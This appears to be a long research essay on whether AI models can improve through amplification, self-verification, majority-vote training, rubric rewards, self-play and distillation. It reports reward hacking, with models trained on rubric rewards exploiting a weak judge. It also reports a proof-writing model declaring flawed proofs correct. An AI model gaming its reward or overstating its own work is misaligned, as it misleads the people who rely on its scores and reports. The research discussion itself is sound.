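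Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a system in which planner agents split a goal into parts and assign them to worker agents, which write the code. Planners never write code, so their context windows don't fill up with detail. Cursor compared an older version of this system with a new one, using the same models and time limits. After four hours, groups of agents using the new version passed between 73 and 85 percent of the test, while those using the old version passed between 11 and 77 percent. All the groups using the new version eventually reached 100 percent.

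The old system failed in ways that Wentworth would recognise. Planners with no information about each other built the same component twice in different styles. In a run with Grok 4.5, agents made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, and their changes conflicted more than 70,000 times. One file had been worked on by 1,173 agents. Cursor stopped that run before the two hours of working time were up. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours, but it made changes at about a seventieth of the rate.

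Cursor achieved this mostly by changing how the agents coordinated. Planners now make sure that no two of them decide the same question. They record decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settles conflicts between changes. All agents read and maintain a common guide. This supports Shah's argument that developers can improve a protocol once and reuse it for every copy. But the shared documents also let agents learn from others anywhere in the group, whereas messages in HCH travel only up and down the tree. Cursor was free to use a pure tree but found it useful to add these other connections.

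Lin also describes several layers of review, with reviewers that are given different material or run on different models. No reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more than any one did alone, because their mistakes differed. Lin suspects that the reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the runs. Cursor didn't publish a run without the reviewers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

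Costs varied far more than results. Using GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's much cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Once a strong model had turned the manual into detailed instructions, cheaper models could follow them. No run used Composer 2.5 as the planner, which would have tested whether copies of a weaker model can together do what a stronger model does, as amplification requires.

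Cursor published no comparison between a group and a single agent. Its extra "solo" runs still used a group, with Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 filling every role, and Cursor graded them only informally. SQLite's code is public and very widely copied, so the models had almost certainly seen it in pretraining. The experiment shows that a good protocol makes a large group much more productive, but not how much the group adds over a single agent with the same budget.

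A newer model didn't necessarily improve the group either. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced runaway spirals unlike anything the other models did. Lin thinks it was more sensitive to the exact wording of instructions, and Cursor had no time to rewrite them.

### What ten times as many agents are worth

A group of agents can look better than a single agent simply because it uses more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* attributes many of the gains from such groups to this. Anthropic's multi-agent research tool, for example, used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. But Epoch AI says a single agent couldn't have used that many tokens well in one context, so running several agents was a practical way to use them.

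According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord finds that a group of A agents performs like one agent that writes A^λ times as many tokens as each of them. Using ten times as many agents has the same effect as having each agent write three to five times as many tokens, so λ lies between about 0.48 and 0.70. Economists use a similar exponent for teams of people who get in each other's way. In one comparison, four agents did as well as a single agent when each wrote half as many tokens as it did. The group used twice as many tokens in total but could finish in half the time.

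So at a fixed total budget, one agent thinking for longer does better than a group. This weakens the case for amplification less than it might seem, because Christiano and colleagues allowed copies to work one after another, as one agent does when it continues from its own notes. The amplification step needs a way to turn extra compute into better answers, and it doesn't matter much whether the agents work side by side. Diminishing returns are a more serious limit. If Ord's rule held for very large groups, 10,000 agents would do only as well as one agent given between 81 and 625 times as many tokens.

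A single agent's advantage may also end once it fills its context window, which for GPT-5.6 Sol holds a million tokens. Ord accepts that his comparison stops before that point. Beyond it, the agent must work from summaries, and he expects its gains to slow. A group might then become competitive, but he isn't sure it would do better, because its members also have to read summaries of each other's work.

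In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents mainly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like. Ord agrees that returns diminish but thinks they remain large enough to matter. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, because effective groups could help AI systems speed up AI research.

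How easily a task splits into independent parts probably explains part of the difference. Moonshot advertises its Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm for work such as finding the top three video creators in each of 100 subjects. The model creates 100 sub-agents, one for each subject, and none has to wait for another. Agents depend on each other much more in a game where each sees only part of a national flag and the group must agree on the country. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, reports that researchers at NTT Research and Harvard got the best results in this game with 16 agents. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses.

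The figure of 16 is specific to the flag game and its way of reaching agreement. But the game shows that agents can become less accurate by talking to each other, a risk that independent voting avoids.

### A problem nobody had solved

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had taken a few days to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the result holds up, the agents have done something no mathematician had managed. Measuring how much it helped to use a group would require a second run, in which a single agent got the same total number of tokens and as much time as it needed.

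One such success would go well beyond the Hanoi result, because nobody could have given the agents a method that was known to work. It wouldn't refute Naam, who doubts that even millions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing up those problems.

### The missing test of a model trained only on text

Dai's impression was about models that had learned to reason from human text. Nearly all the models in these experiments had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and in some cases that training had taught them to cooperate. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said in interviews cited in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents. They get tools for messaging each other and are encouraged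 to reach goals together. Brown called this kind of training very difficult. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning to teach K2.5 when to create sub-agents and what to assign them.

The success of these groups is therefore evidence for amplification combined with reinforcement learning. It could also support Dai's suspicion, if the models cooperated badly until developers trained them to cooperate. Brown said in June 2025 that attempts to make agents cooperate hadn't worked very well, though he blamed methods that relied on too much hand-holding.

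GPT-4.1 mini, a non-reasoning model, comes closest to an exception. Meyerson and colleagues found that small models without long reasoning made about as few errors per move as more advanced reasoning models, so heavy RLVR seems unnecessary for simple steps. But GPT-4.1 mini probably wasn't trained only on text. Reinforcement learning from human ratings is standard for such models, though OpenAI hasn't published the full training recipe.

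A proper test would start from a strong base model that had seen little or no text written by other models. Microsoft AI excluded such text when it pretrained MAI-Thinking-1, so a copy saved at the end of pretraining would be a good candidate. Microsoft could train that copy, without rewards, on a few thousand human-written examples of dividing up questions and combining the answers, then compare it with the finished MAI-Thinking-1, which has been through reinforcement learning.

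Both models would then attempt the same 200 new programming problems, chosen so that a single short attempt nearly always fails. Hidden tests would score the final programs but give no feedback during the work. Each model would try every problem in four ways:

1. One copy works for as long as the budget allows, keeping notes.
2. Many copies work separately, and the system picks the program whose outputs most often agree with the others'.
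3. Copies divide the problem themselves and combine the results.
4. Copies work on the parts of a division written by an expert.

All four would get the same total number of tokens per problem, first one million and then ten million. That comes to 17.6 billion tokens, or about $18,000 at $1 per million.

The gap between the third and fourth methods would measure how much a model loses by dividing problems badly. If the text-trained model does well only with the expert's division, it can do the parts but lacks the insight to find them. If it fails even then, the parts are too hard for it. Dai's impression would be doubtful if the text-trained model's copies, dividing the problems themselves, clearly beat the first two methods, and by a wider margin with the larger budget. If only MAI-Thinking-1 showed that pattern, that would suggest that amplification can work, but that a model needs reinforcement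 learning before it can make much use of its copies.

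## Whether a model can improve when nothing outside it checks the answer

Even if a group of copies of a model outperforms a single copy, the copies must judge for themselves which of the group's answers are right, because amplification has no outside checker. A round of training can then improve the model only if the copies are better at judging answers than at producing them.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as in sudoku, but someone who doesn't know what year a restaurant opened can't check anyone else's guess.

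### Measuring the gap between judging and answering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into a measure, which they call the generation-verification gap. A model f answers a set of questions, and a model g, which can be the same model, scores the answers. The researchers keep only the answers with high scores. If J stands for average accuracy, then

gap(f, g) = J(answers from f that g keeps) − J(all answers from f)

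Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time and, when it reviews its answers, approves 90 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it keeps 36 right and 36 wrong. Half of the kept answers are correct, compared with 40 percent of the original answers, so the gap is 10 points. A model that is already right 99 percent of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement. In this example the room is 60 points, which gives 10/60, or about 17 percent.

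If the developer then trains the model on the answers it kept,

J(new model) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε

where ε is the accuracy lost in distillation, which the gap has to exceed in every round.

The gap depends heavily on the task. On trivia questions it was close to zero. A Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than 0.3 points, presumably because a model that gets a date wrong also marks the wrong date as correct. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering roughly tripled the same model's accuracy, from 9 to 26 percent. Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, probably because they couldn't reliably check a finished grid, even though the check is simple.

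In mathematics, with a suitable way of scoring answers, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. This supports Dai's first diagnosis, according to which better models would get more out of amplification. But when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers to school arithmetic problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and about as quickly at 72 billion parameters as at 7 billion. In the smallest of these models, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the model was losing rare correct answers. However, these were base models from 2024 or earlier, and they reviewed each answer only once, in at most 512 tokens. Current reasoning models can examine an answer for much longer.

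Experiments on self-correction in 2023 had already given a poor impression. Researchers asked models such as GPT-4 to review their own reasoning without outside feedback, and the answers often got no better or got worse. This can happen even if a model fixes mistakes much more readily than it makes them. If each review corrects a share a of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, repeated reviews bring accuracy to

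a / (a + b)

If each review corrects 20 percent of a model's wrong answers and changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, accuracy settles at 80 percent after repeated reviews. A model that starts at 90 percent therefore becomes less accurate by checking its work, falling to 87.5 percent after one review.

Those results are now mostly of historical interest, because newer training methods make models check their own answers. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) lists backtracking and self-verification among the behaviours that appear when reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions. But a checker supplied that reward, so better self-correction today doesn't show that a model could have learned it without one.

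### Training on the majority vote

A developer without an answer key can have the model answer a problem several times and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one, whether or not it is right. Other methods reward the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gives to its own tokens. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of reward, which they call intrinsic because the signal comes entirely from the model.

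The researchers trained a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the true answers. At first the votes worked as well as the true answers on three sets of contest problems, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Changing the settings only delayed the fall, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

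A single problem shows how errors take hold. Suppose 60 percent of a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, 30 percent give the right answer, and the rest are scattered. If p is the share of samples that give the most common answer, training fully on that vote would change it to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its previous version. With β = 1, the share goes from 60 percent to 80, then 92, 97, 99 and finally 99.6 percent after five rounds. The right answer falls from 30 percent to about 0.3 percent. Real updates are smaller than this, so the process takes more steps, but it moves in the same direction. With an answer key, the same samples would have taught the model the opposite, because only the 30 percent would have earned a reward.

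If the most common answer is right, training on majority votes makes the model more reliable, and can raise the accuracy of a single attempt to about what the majority vote had at the start. After that, the attempts all agree, so a vote is no more accurate than a single attempt. Voting could keep a long Towers of Hanoi run on track because it only selected moves and never changed the model.

The formula predicts a plateau, but some models did much worse than that. It assumes that the most common answer to each problem never changes, so a model whose most common answer was initially correct on some problems should stay correct on them. In the worst runs, the rewards eventually matched the truth less than 1 percent of the time, so the most common answer must have changed even on those problems. One likely reason is that a habit that produces agreement on one problem can spread to the rest.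 These habits were particularly obvious when the model was rewarded for confidence. Rewarding a high product of token probabilities favours short answers, and the model's answers became very brief. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token favours predictable text, and the model began to repeat itself.

He, Zuo and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

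### Why small sets of problems are safer

Training on majority votes stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suspect that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. By their measure, training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32. The stability on small sets makes the method usable on a small test that the model is about to take. Training on votes for 40 contest problems improved the model's results on those problems and on AIME.

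They then chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. As expected, the model became certain of its wrong answers, but its scores on AIME and another contest still improved. Since those answers can't have taught it correct mathematics, it more likely learned to finish in the required format, or to commit to the line of reasoning it already favoured. Some of the early gain in the larger runs may have the same cause, which makes that gain weaker evidence that a model can teach itself mathematics by voting.

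The starting model also made a large difference. A Llama base model collapsed within 40 steps, while a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 kept its rewards more than 80 percent accurate throughout. Some of this stability probably came from the checker used to train R1.

He, Zuo and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to judge each answer instead of counting votes. They used Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7. Finding 3 × 5 + 7 takes some searching, but simple arithmetic settles whether any answer is right in a few seconds. With the model's own verdicts as the reward, accuracy kept rising. The verdicts became less reliable around step 200 but then recovered. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters went from just over 60 percent accuracy to more than 80 percent.

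### A judge trained on experts' scores

Checking a proof takes much more skill than checking a sum. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a verifier, a model that checks proofs. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with small errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The researchers then rewarded the verifier for predicting these scores.

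A verifier can give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that don't exist. To prevent this, the mathematicians also scored the verifier's written criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model to judge whether the faults the verifier reported were real. Adding the second model's judgement to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before.

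The verifier next supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. Before this training, the proof writer tended to declare its own work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for honest self-assessment as well:

R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and R_Z measures how accurately the model assessed it. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the model correctly marks it as 0, but earns nothing if the model presents it as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

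The outside information was the contest problems, the researchers' scoring rules, and the mathematicians' scores for proofs and criticisms. In the last two rounds of training, no person labelled any new proofs. Many copies of the verifier examined each proof, and other copies checked the faults that the first ones reported. A proof got full marks only if no reported fault held up, and the researchers used these marks as labels to train the next verifier. This is close to Christiano's loop, with judgements in place of answers. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with the experts.

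Using a lot of inference compute, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these solutions, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. They are the strongest evidence here that models can learn to judge work that no program can grade, but two rounds without human labels are too few to show that the loop could have kept going.

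### Rubrics for questions without one right answer

Medical advice has no equivalent of a complete proof, but a doctor can write a rubric, which lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. If a patient on a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen, the rubric might include a warning about bleeding (weight 1.0), a safer alternative (0.7), and advice about dosage (0.3). An answer with the warning and the dosage advice but no alternative scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65.

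Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters this way in medicine and science. Three kinds of outside information entered. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics, usually from reference answers that came from experts or stronger models, and GPT-4o-mini judged the student's work. One experiment used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, to compare training signals:

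| What determined the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| The judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| The judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using a rubric from a stronger model instead of a plain rating added about 8 points, and basing the rubric on a reference answer added 4 more. The student supplied neither the rubric nor the reference answer.

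GPT-4o-mini also graded the medical tests, so the student may partly have learned to satisfy this judge. A gain on multiple-choice science questions is some evidence of wider improvement. But Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that training does exploit this judge. In medicine, among the rubric items that GPT-4o-mini marked as newly satisfied, the share that three frontier models unanimously rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. Often the judge gave full credit when a response met only one of an item's two requirements. The model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of the gain.

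Using the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge helped a great deal. The rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine, and HealthBench scores were still improving when training ended. But judges comparing the answers without a rubric still preferred the model from before training. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes training on the combined verdicts of several judges, which could reduce mistakes the judges don't share but can't add a requirement that the rubric left out.

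### Self-play with Python as the referee

A programming language can check a language model's answers, much as the rules of Go determined whether AlphaGo Zero had won. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both invents and solves small programming puzzles. It might write a program that sorts a list and returns the second item, with [4, 1, 3] as the input. Python runs the program and returns 3. From this the system can make three kinds of puzzle, where the model must predict the output, find an input that gives 3, or write a program that fits several examples.

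The model receives one reward for solving puzzles and another for inventing puzzles of useful difficulty. If it succeeds in a fraction r of its attempts at a puzzle, the reward for inventing that puzzle is 1 − r. The reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. For a puzzle solved in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75.

The researchers chose the three kinds of puzzle but provided no human-written problems or answers, and the only program they supplied was one that returns its input unchanged. During training, the outside information comes from running each program. Python supplies no facts about the world, but it does long calculations reliably, which the model can't yet do. The starting model had also learned a lot of code in pretraining. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics and coding tests from 40.2 to 50.4 percent,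 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Gains were larger for a 14-billion-parameter model and smaller for a 3-billion-parameter one, whose progress on tasks like its training puzzles levelled off.

R-Zero keeps the inventor and the solver but uses majority votes in place of Python. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that its progress stagnates early. The inventor is rewarded most when the solver's answers disagree, and it can cause disagreement without having learned what makes a question hard. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives an example in which unguided self-play lengthened a problem's story without changing the mathematics. Its remedy is a separate language model that diagnoses the solver's mistakes, which again brings in outside judgement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey,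 cites a study in which self-play collapsed unless the training data was filtered and the rewards were also tied to reality.

A model can also write the programs that check answers. He, Weir and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 418 programs that generate logic puzzles and check the solutions, starting from topics partly drawn from existing tests. Training on these puzzles raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 65.9 to 75.2 percent on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Training on answers that Claude had worked out without code produced less than a third of that improvement. Claude could write correct checkers for puzzles it couldn't reliably solve, so a model may be able to extend its own supply of checkable tasks. In this study, however, the model that wrote the checkers was much stronger than the model being trained.

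### What would count as a self-sustaining loop

Models have so far improved on only a narrow range of tasks in fields where no program can check the work. The largest gains are in written proofs, where experts largely agree on what is correct and the verifier was first trained on their judgments. In medicine, small models have improved with help from larger ones, but training can partly exploit flaws in the judges that score them. None of these experiments involved a question as hard to judge as the choice between two transit systems.

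Written proofs would be a good area in which to test whether a model can keep improving without outside checks. A developer could start with a strong model and a trained verifier, then stop all outside help. For the next twenty rounds, copies of the current model would invent problems, write proofs and judge them. To measure progress, the developer would give a single copy new problems after each round and have it write the proofs in a form that a proof assistant can check. The developer would never use those results in training.

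Accuracy would have to keep rising long after the third round, by which point the models in *Mind the Gap* had stopped improving, and the gap would have to stay larger than the loss in distillation. A second copy of the starting model, trained on the same number of unfiltered proofs, would show how much of the gain came only from practice with the format. The final model should also solve problems that one large group of copies of the original model can't solve using the whole experiment's compute. Otherwise the twenty rounds may only have trained the model to do with less compute what the first group could already do.

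Success with proofs wouldn't guarantee success in politics or economics. To test a model in those fields, researchers could train it on its own forecasts of events in the coming year, which nobody could check during training, and then check its forecasts a year later.

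## Whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a kind of amplification

One of the replies to Dai argued that RLVR already contains much of the loop he was asking about, because training teaches a model to do quickly what it first took a long time to work out. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts. With sixteen attempts and a checker to pick a correct one, it succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent, of the time. If training then raises the success rate of a single attempt to 81 percent, the model can do in one attempt what used to take sixteen. On this view, the sixteen attempts and the checker are the amplification step, and the update to the model's weights is distillation.

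"Faster" here means in fewer attempts. Each attempt may get longer, as R1-Zero's did.

### Search in AlphaGo Zero

The best case for this view comes from a Go program that DeepMind announced on 18 October 2017 in *AlphaGo Zero*, by Silver and Hassabis. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's neural network, which takes a board position and gives a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet, and the network estimates who is winning there. Moves that lead to good positions get more visits, and the program turns the visit counts into new probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does.

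The program plays against itself in this way until the game ends and the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training then minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p

The first part moves the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the second moves its initial guess towards the move the search ranked highest. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target.

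The day after the announcement, Christiano wrote *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which called the program a proof of concept for his scheme. The search is the amplification step, and training p to match it is distillation. He suggested that outside Go, a question-answering system could replace the network, and splitting up a question could replace the search.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and after 72 hours it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, over 29 million games of self-play. It was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, so the network with search would win practically every game against the network alone. Search still helped this much at the end of training, whereas the language models in *Mind the Gap* lost almost all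 the benefit of filtering their own answers within two or three rounds.

For most of the game, AlphaGo Zero's search relies on v, the network's own estimate of who will win, whereas Christiano's essay describes the search as playing a game out to see who wins. The network's estimates therefore largely determine the search's choice of move, much as in iterated amplification. Once the game is finished, the rules determine the winner, which shows whether those estimates were right.

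Charlie Steiner, commenting on the essay, argued that AlphaGo Zero's method works because somebody eventually wins, which ties the network's predictions to real outcomes. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter suggested that amplification is grounded too, because the people at the bottom of the tree have to answer without help. Steiner agreed that this was true of the training data, but pointed out that a simulated game has a winner even when both players move at random, a signal that a group discussing a question doesn't get.

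### Expert iteration and STaR

AlphaGo Zero is a form of expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow "expert", usually a tree search, finds good moves, and a fast "apprentice" network learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the expert's next search.

They tested this on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The apprentice learned to play about as well as the search it imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the apprentice guided the search, the guided search won 97 percent of its games against the original. Guidance made each simulation take twice as long, but running twice as many unguided simulations instead would have won only 56 percent. Distillation therefore made the next amplification step much stronger, which is necessary for the loop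 to keep going.

Anthony and colleagues also point out that in each round the apprentice can gain at most the expert's current advantage over it, and gains less if it imitates the expert poorly. The same two factors limit iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues describe as closely related to expert iteration "except that it uses no external reward function".

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar loop to a 6-billion-parameter language model nearly three years before DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and used the improved model to produce the next batch. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out, the model scored 72.5 percent,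 compared with 73.0 percent for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

Keeping only the correct answers is close to the simplest form of RLVR. If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the update follows the average of

R · ∇ log P(reasoning, answer)

where ∇ log P is the direction in which to change the weights to make that output more likely. A wrong answer contributes nothing. GRPO goes further by also making wrong answers less likely.

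But STaR's expert is much weaker than the one used for Hex, because an answer key stays the same while a tree search gets stronger as the network improves. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stalled once the model could solve no new training problems. They therefore showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed, asked it to write reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on the reasoning as though it had never seen the answer. This often raised accuracy, but it works only where someone already knows the answer.

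### The two loops compared

| | AlphaGo Zero | RLVR | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces a better answer | 1,600 simulations per move | Many attempts at the same problem | Copies that split the question and combine the replies |
| What selects it | The network's estimates, corrected by the results of finished games | A checker | The overseer's judgement |
| What the model learns to match | The search's preferred moves and the winner | Its own attempts that earned a reward | The group's answer |
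| Where new information enters | The rules of Go | The checker's verdict | The overseer's knowledge and any sources the group consults |

The selector is the decisive difference between the two methods, because changing it turns one into the other. Suppose several copies divide up a programming problem, and the developer trains on their program only if it passes a set of tests. The copies cooperate as Christiano proposed, but this is RLVR with a more elaborate way of producing attempts. Now suppose the copies make separate attempts and the model itself decides which attempt is right. Training can now reinforce a mistake that the copies share, as it did in the experiments with majority votes, even though no copy has split the problem.

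The way the copies produce answers still matters, because a group may solve problems on which RLVR would otherwise have nothing to reward.

The reply to Dai is therefore right about the mechanism. RLVR shows that developers can repeatedly turn extra compute into better answers and train a model on the results. It doesn't show that the loop would work without a checker, and Christiano designed amplification for questions that don't have one. Go is an especially easy case because its rules determine the score, while there are no such rules for a transit system. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* (2018), Alex Mennen observes that people measure success at Go on a single scale and can measure all of it using the rules.

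### If training only narrows what the model does

Yue and colleagues found that base models, given enough attempts, overtake their RLVR-trained versions. One commenter on LessWrong drew the opposite conclusion from this, arguing that if RLVR only favours answers the model could already produce, it does no real amplification and can't drive a repeated loop. The commenter later learned that the largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters, and thought this substantially weakened the finding. Another participant suggested that RLVR might make one attempt about as good as 400 attempts by the base model. That would be very useful, but AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, seemed to have no such limit.

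Pass@k is a good test of this disagreement, because k attempts and a checker make up RLVR's amplified model. A rise in pass@1 means distillation is working, and if pass@256 rises too, the next round starts with a stronger amplified model. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, pass@1 rose but pass@256 fell, so another round would have started with a weaker amplified model. In Hex, by contrast, both the apprentice and the search it guided improved.

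The more favourable results do little to change this, because ProRL lost more problems than it gained, and Cai and colleagues relied on a teacher's solutions. So the commenter's conclusion is reasonable for small models if the amplification step consists only of repeated attempts.

It is much less convincing if the copies divide the work. Suppose a task needs 50 separate calls to the model, all of which must be right. If RLVR raises the model's accuracy on each call from 90 percent to 99 percent, the copies' chance of completing the task rises from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent, even if the model has learned no new sub-task.

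### How DeepSeek-V4 learned from its specialists

RLVR distills through rewards, but a developer can also train one model to match another directly. A LessWrong commenter claimed in 2026 that DeepSeek had done this for the final version of DeepSeek-V4, without any reinforcement learning at that stage. DeepSeek's technical report on a preview of the model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), supports the claim. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, each on examples and then with reinforcement learning using GRPO. For its previous model, DeepSeek had next used reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, but for V4 it "entirely replaced" that stage with on-policy distillation, in which a single student model learned from more than ten specialists.

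In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and a teacher reads the same text and gives its own probabilities for each next token. DeepSeek trained the student to minimise

Σ w_i · KL(student ‖ specialist i)

where w_i is the weight of each specialist. If q is the student's probability for a token and p the teacher's, the divergence KL is the sum of q · log(q/p) over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two agree completely. Suppose the student considers two tokens equally likely, and the teacher gives them 90 and 10 percent. The divergence is

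0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

using natural logarithms, and training moves the student towards the teacher's choice. The mathematics specialist guides the student on mathematics, and the coding specialist on code. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which a routing rule picks one teacher for each question.

Whether this counts as "no reinforcement learning" depends partly on definitions. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that the update has the same form as a reinforcement learning update with a separate signal for each token. In the example above, a student that writes the teacher's preferred token gets a signal of log(0.9/0.5), or +0.59, and one that writes the other token gets −1.61. But the signal comes from the teacher's probabilities, not from a check of the finished answer. DeepSeek compares probabilities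 over the whole vocabulary because using only the token the student wrote often made training unstable.

A teacher can therefore help with a problem the student always gets wrong, by correcting the attempt token by token. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this on artificial tasks with four models. When the student lacked a skill the teacher had, its accuracy rose from near zero to above 95 percent, but when it lacked facts the teacher had, its accuracy never got much above 30 percent. The teacher gave the right digits high probability, but the student kept guessing among candidates it couldn't tell apart. If this holds for larger models, on-policy distillation could pass on a group's way of solving problems much better than the facts the group had looked up or measured.

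The student also has trouble learning steps it would almost never take. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that uses less computation by comparing only the student's 16 most likely tokens, so training never directly raises the probability of any other token. DeepSeek's comparison has no cut-off, but training still only weakly raises the probability of a token that the student gives almost no chance.

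DeepSeek-V4 shows that distillation works on a very large model. DeepSeek estimates that the strongest version, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. DeepSeek also trained some specialists with penalties for long reasoning, so part of the aim was to reach answers with fewer tokens. But the specialists didn't solve problems together. The student learned to match whichever specialist suited the task, whereas in Christiano's scheme it would learn to match a group's answer.

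When training DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek used programs to check answers where it could. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained judged answers against rubrics, and DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to improve its judging. Having the model judge answers is closer to amplification, although the rubrics and a small number of human annotations still supplied outside guidance. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores "highly robust", but a company's assessment of its own model is weak evidence that the model didn't learn to exploit mistakes in its own judging.

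*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes a variant even closer to Christiano's distillation step. One model acts as both teacher and student but sees different text in each role. A developer could show the teacher the notes of a group that had divided up a problem, then train the student to reach the group's conclusion without seeing the notes.

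## What the shift means for alignment plans built on amplification

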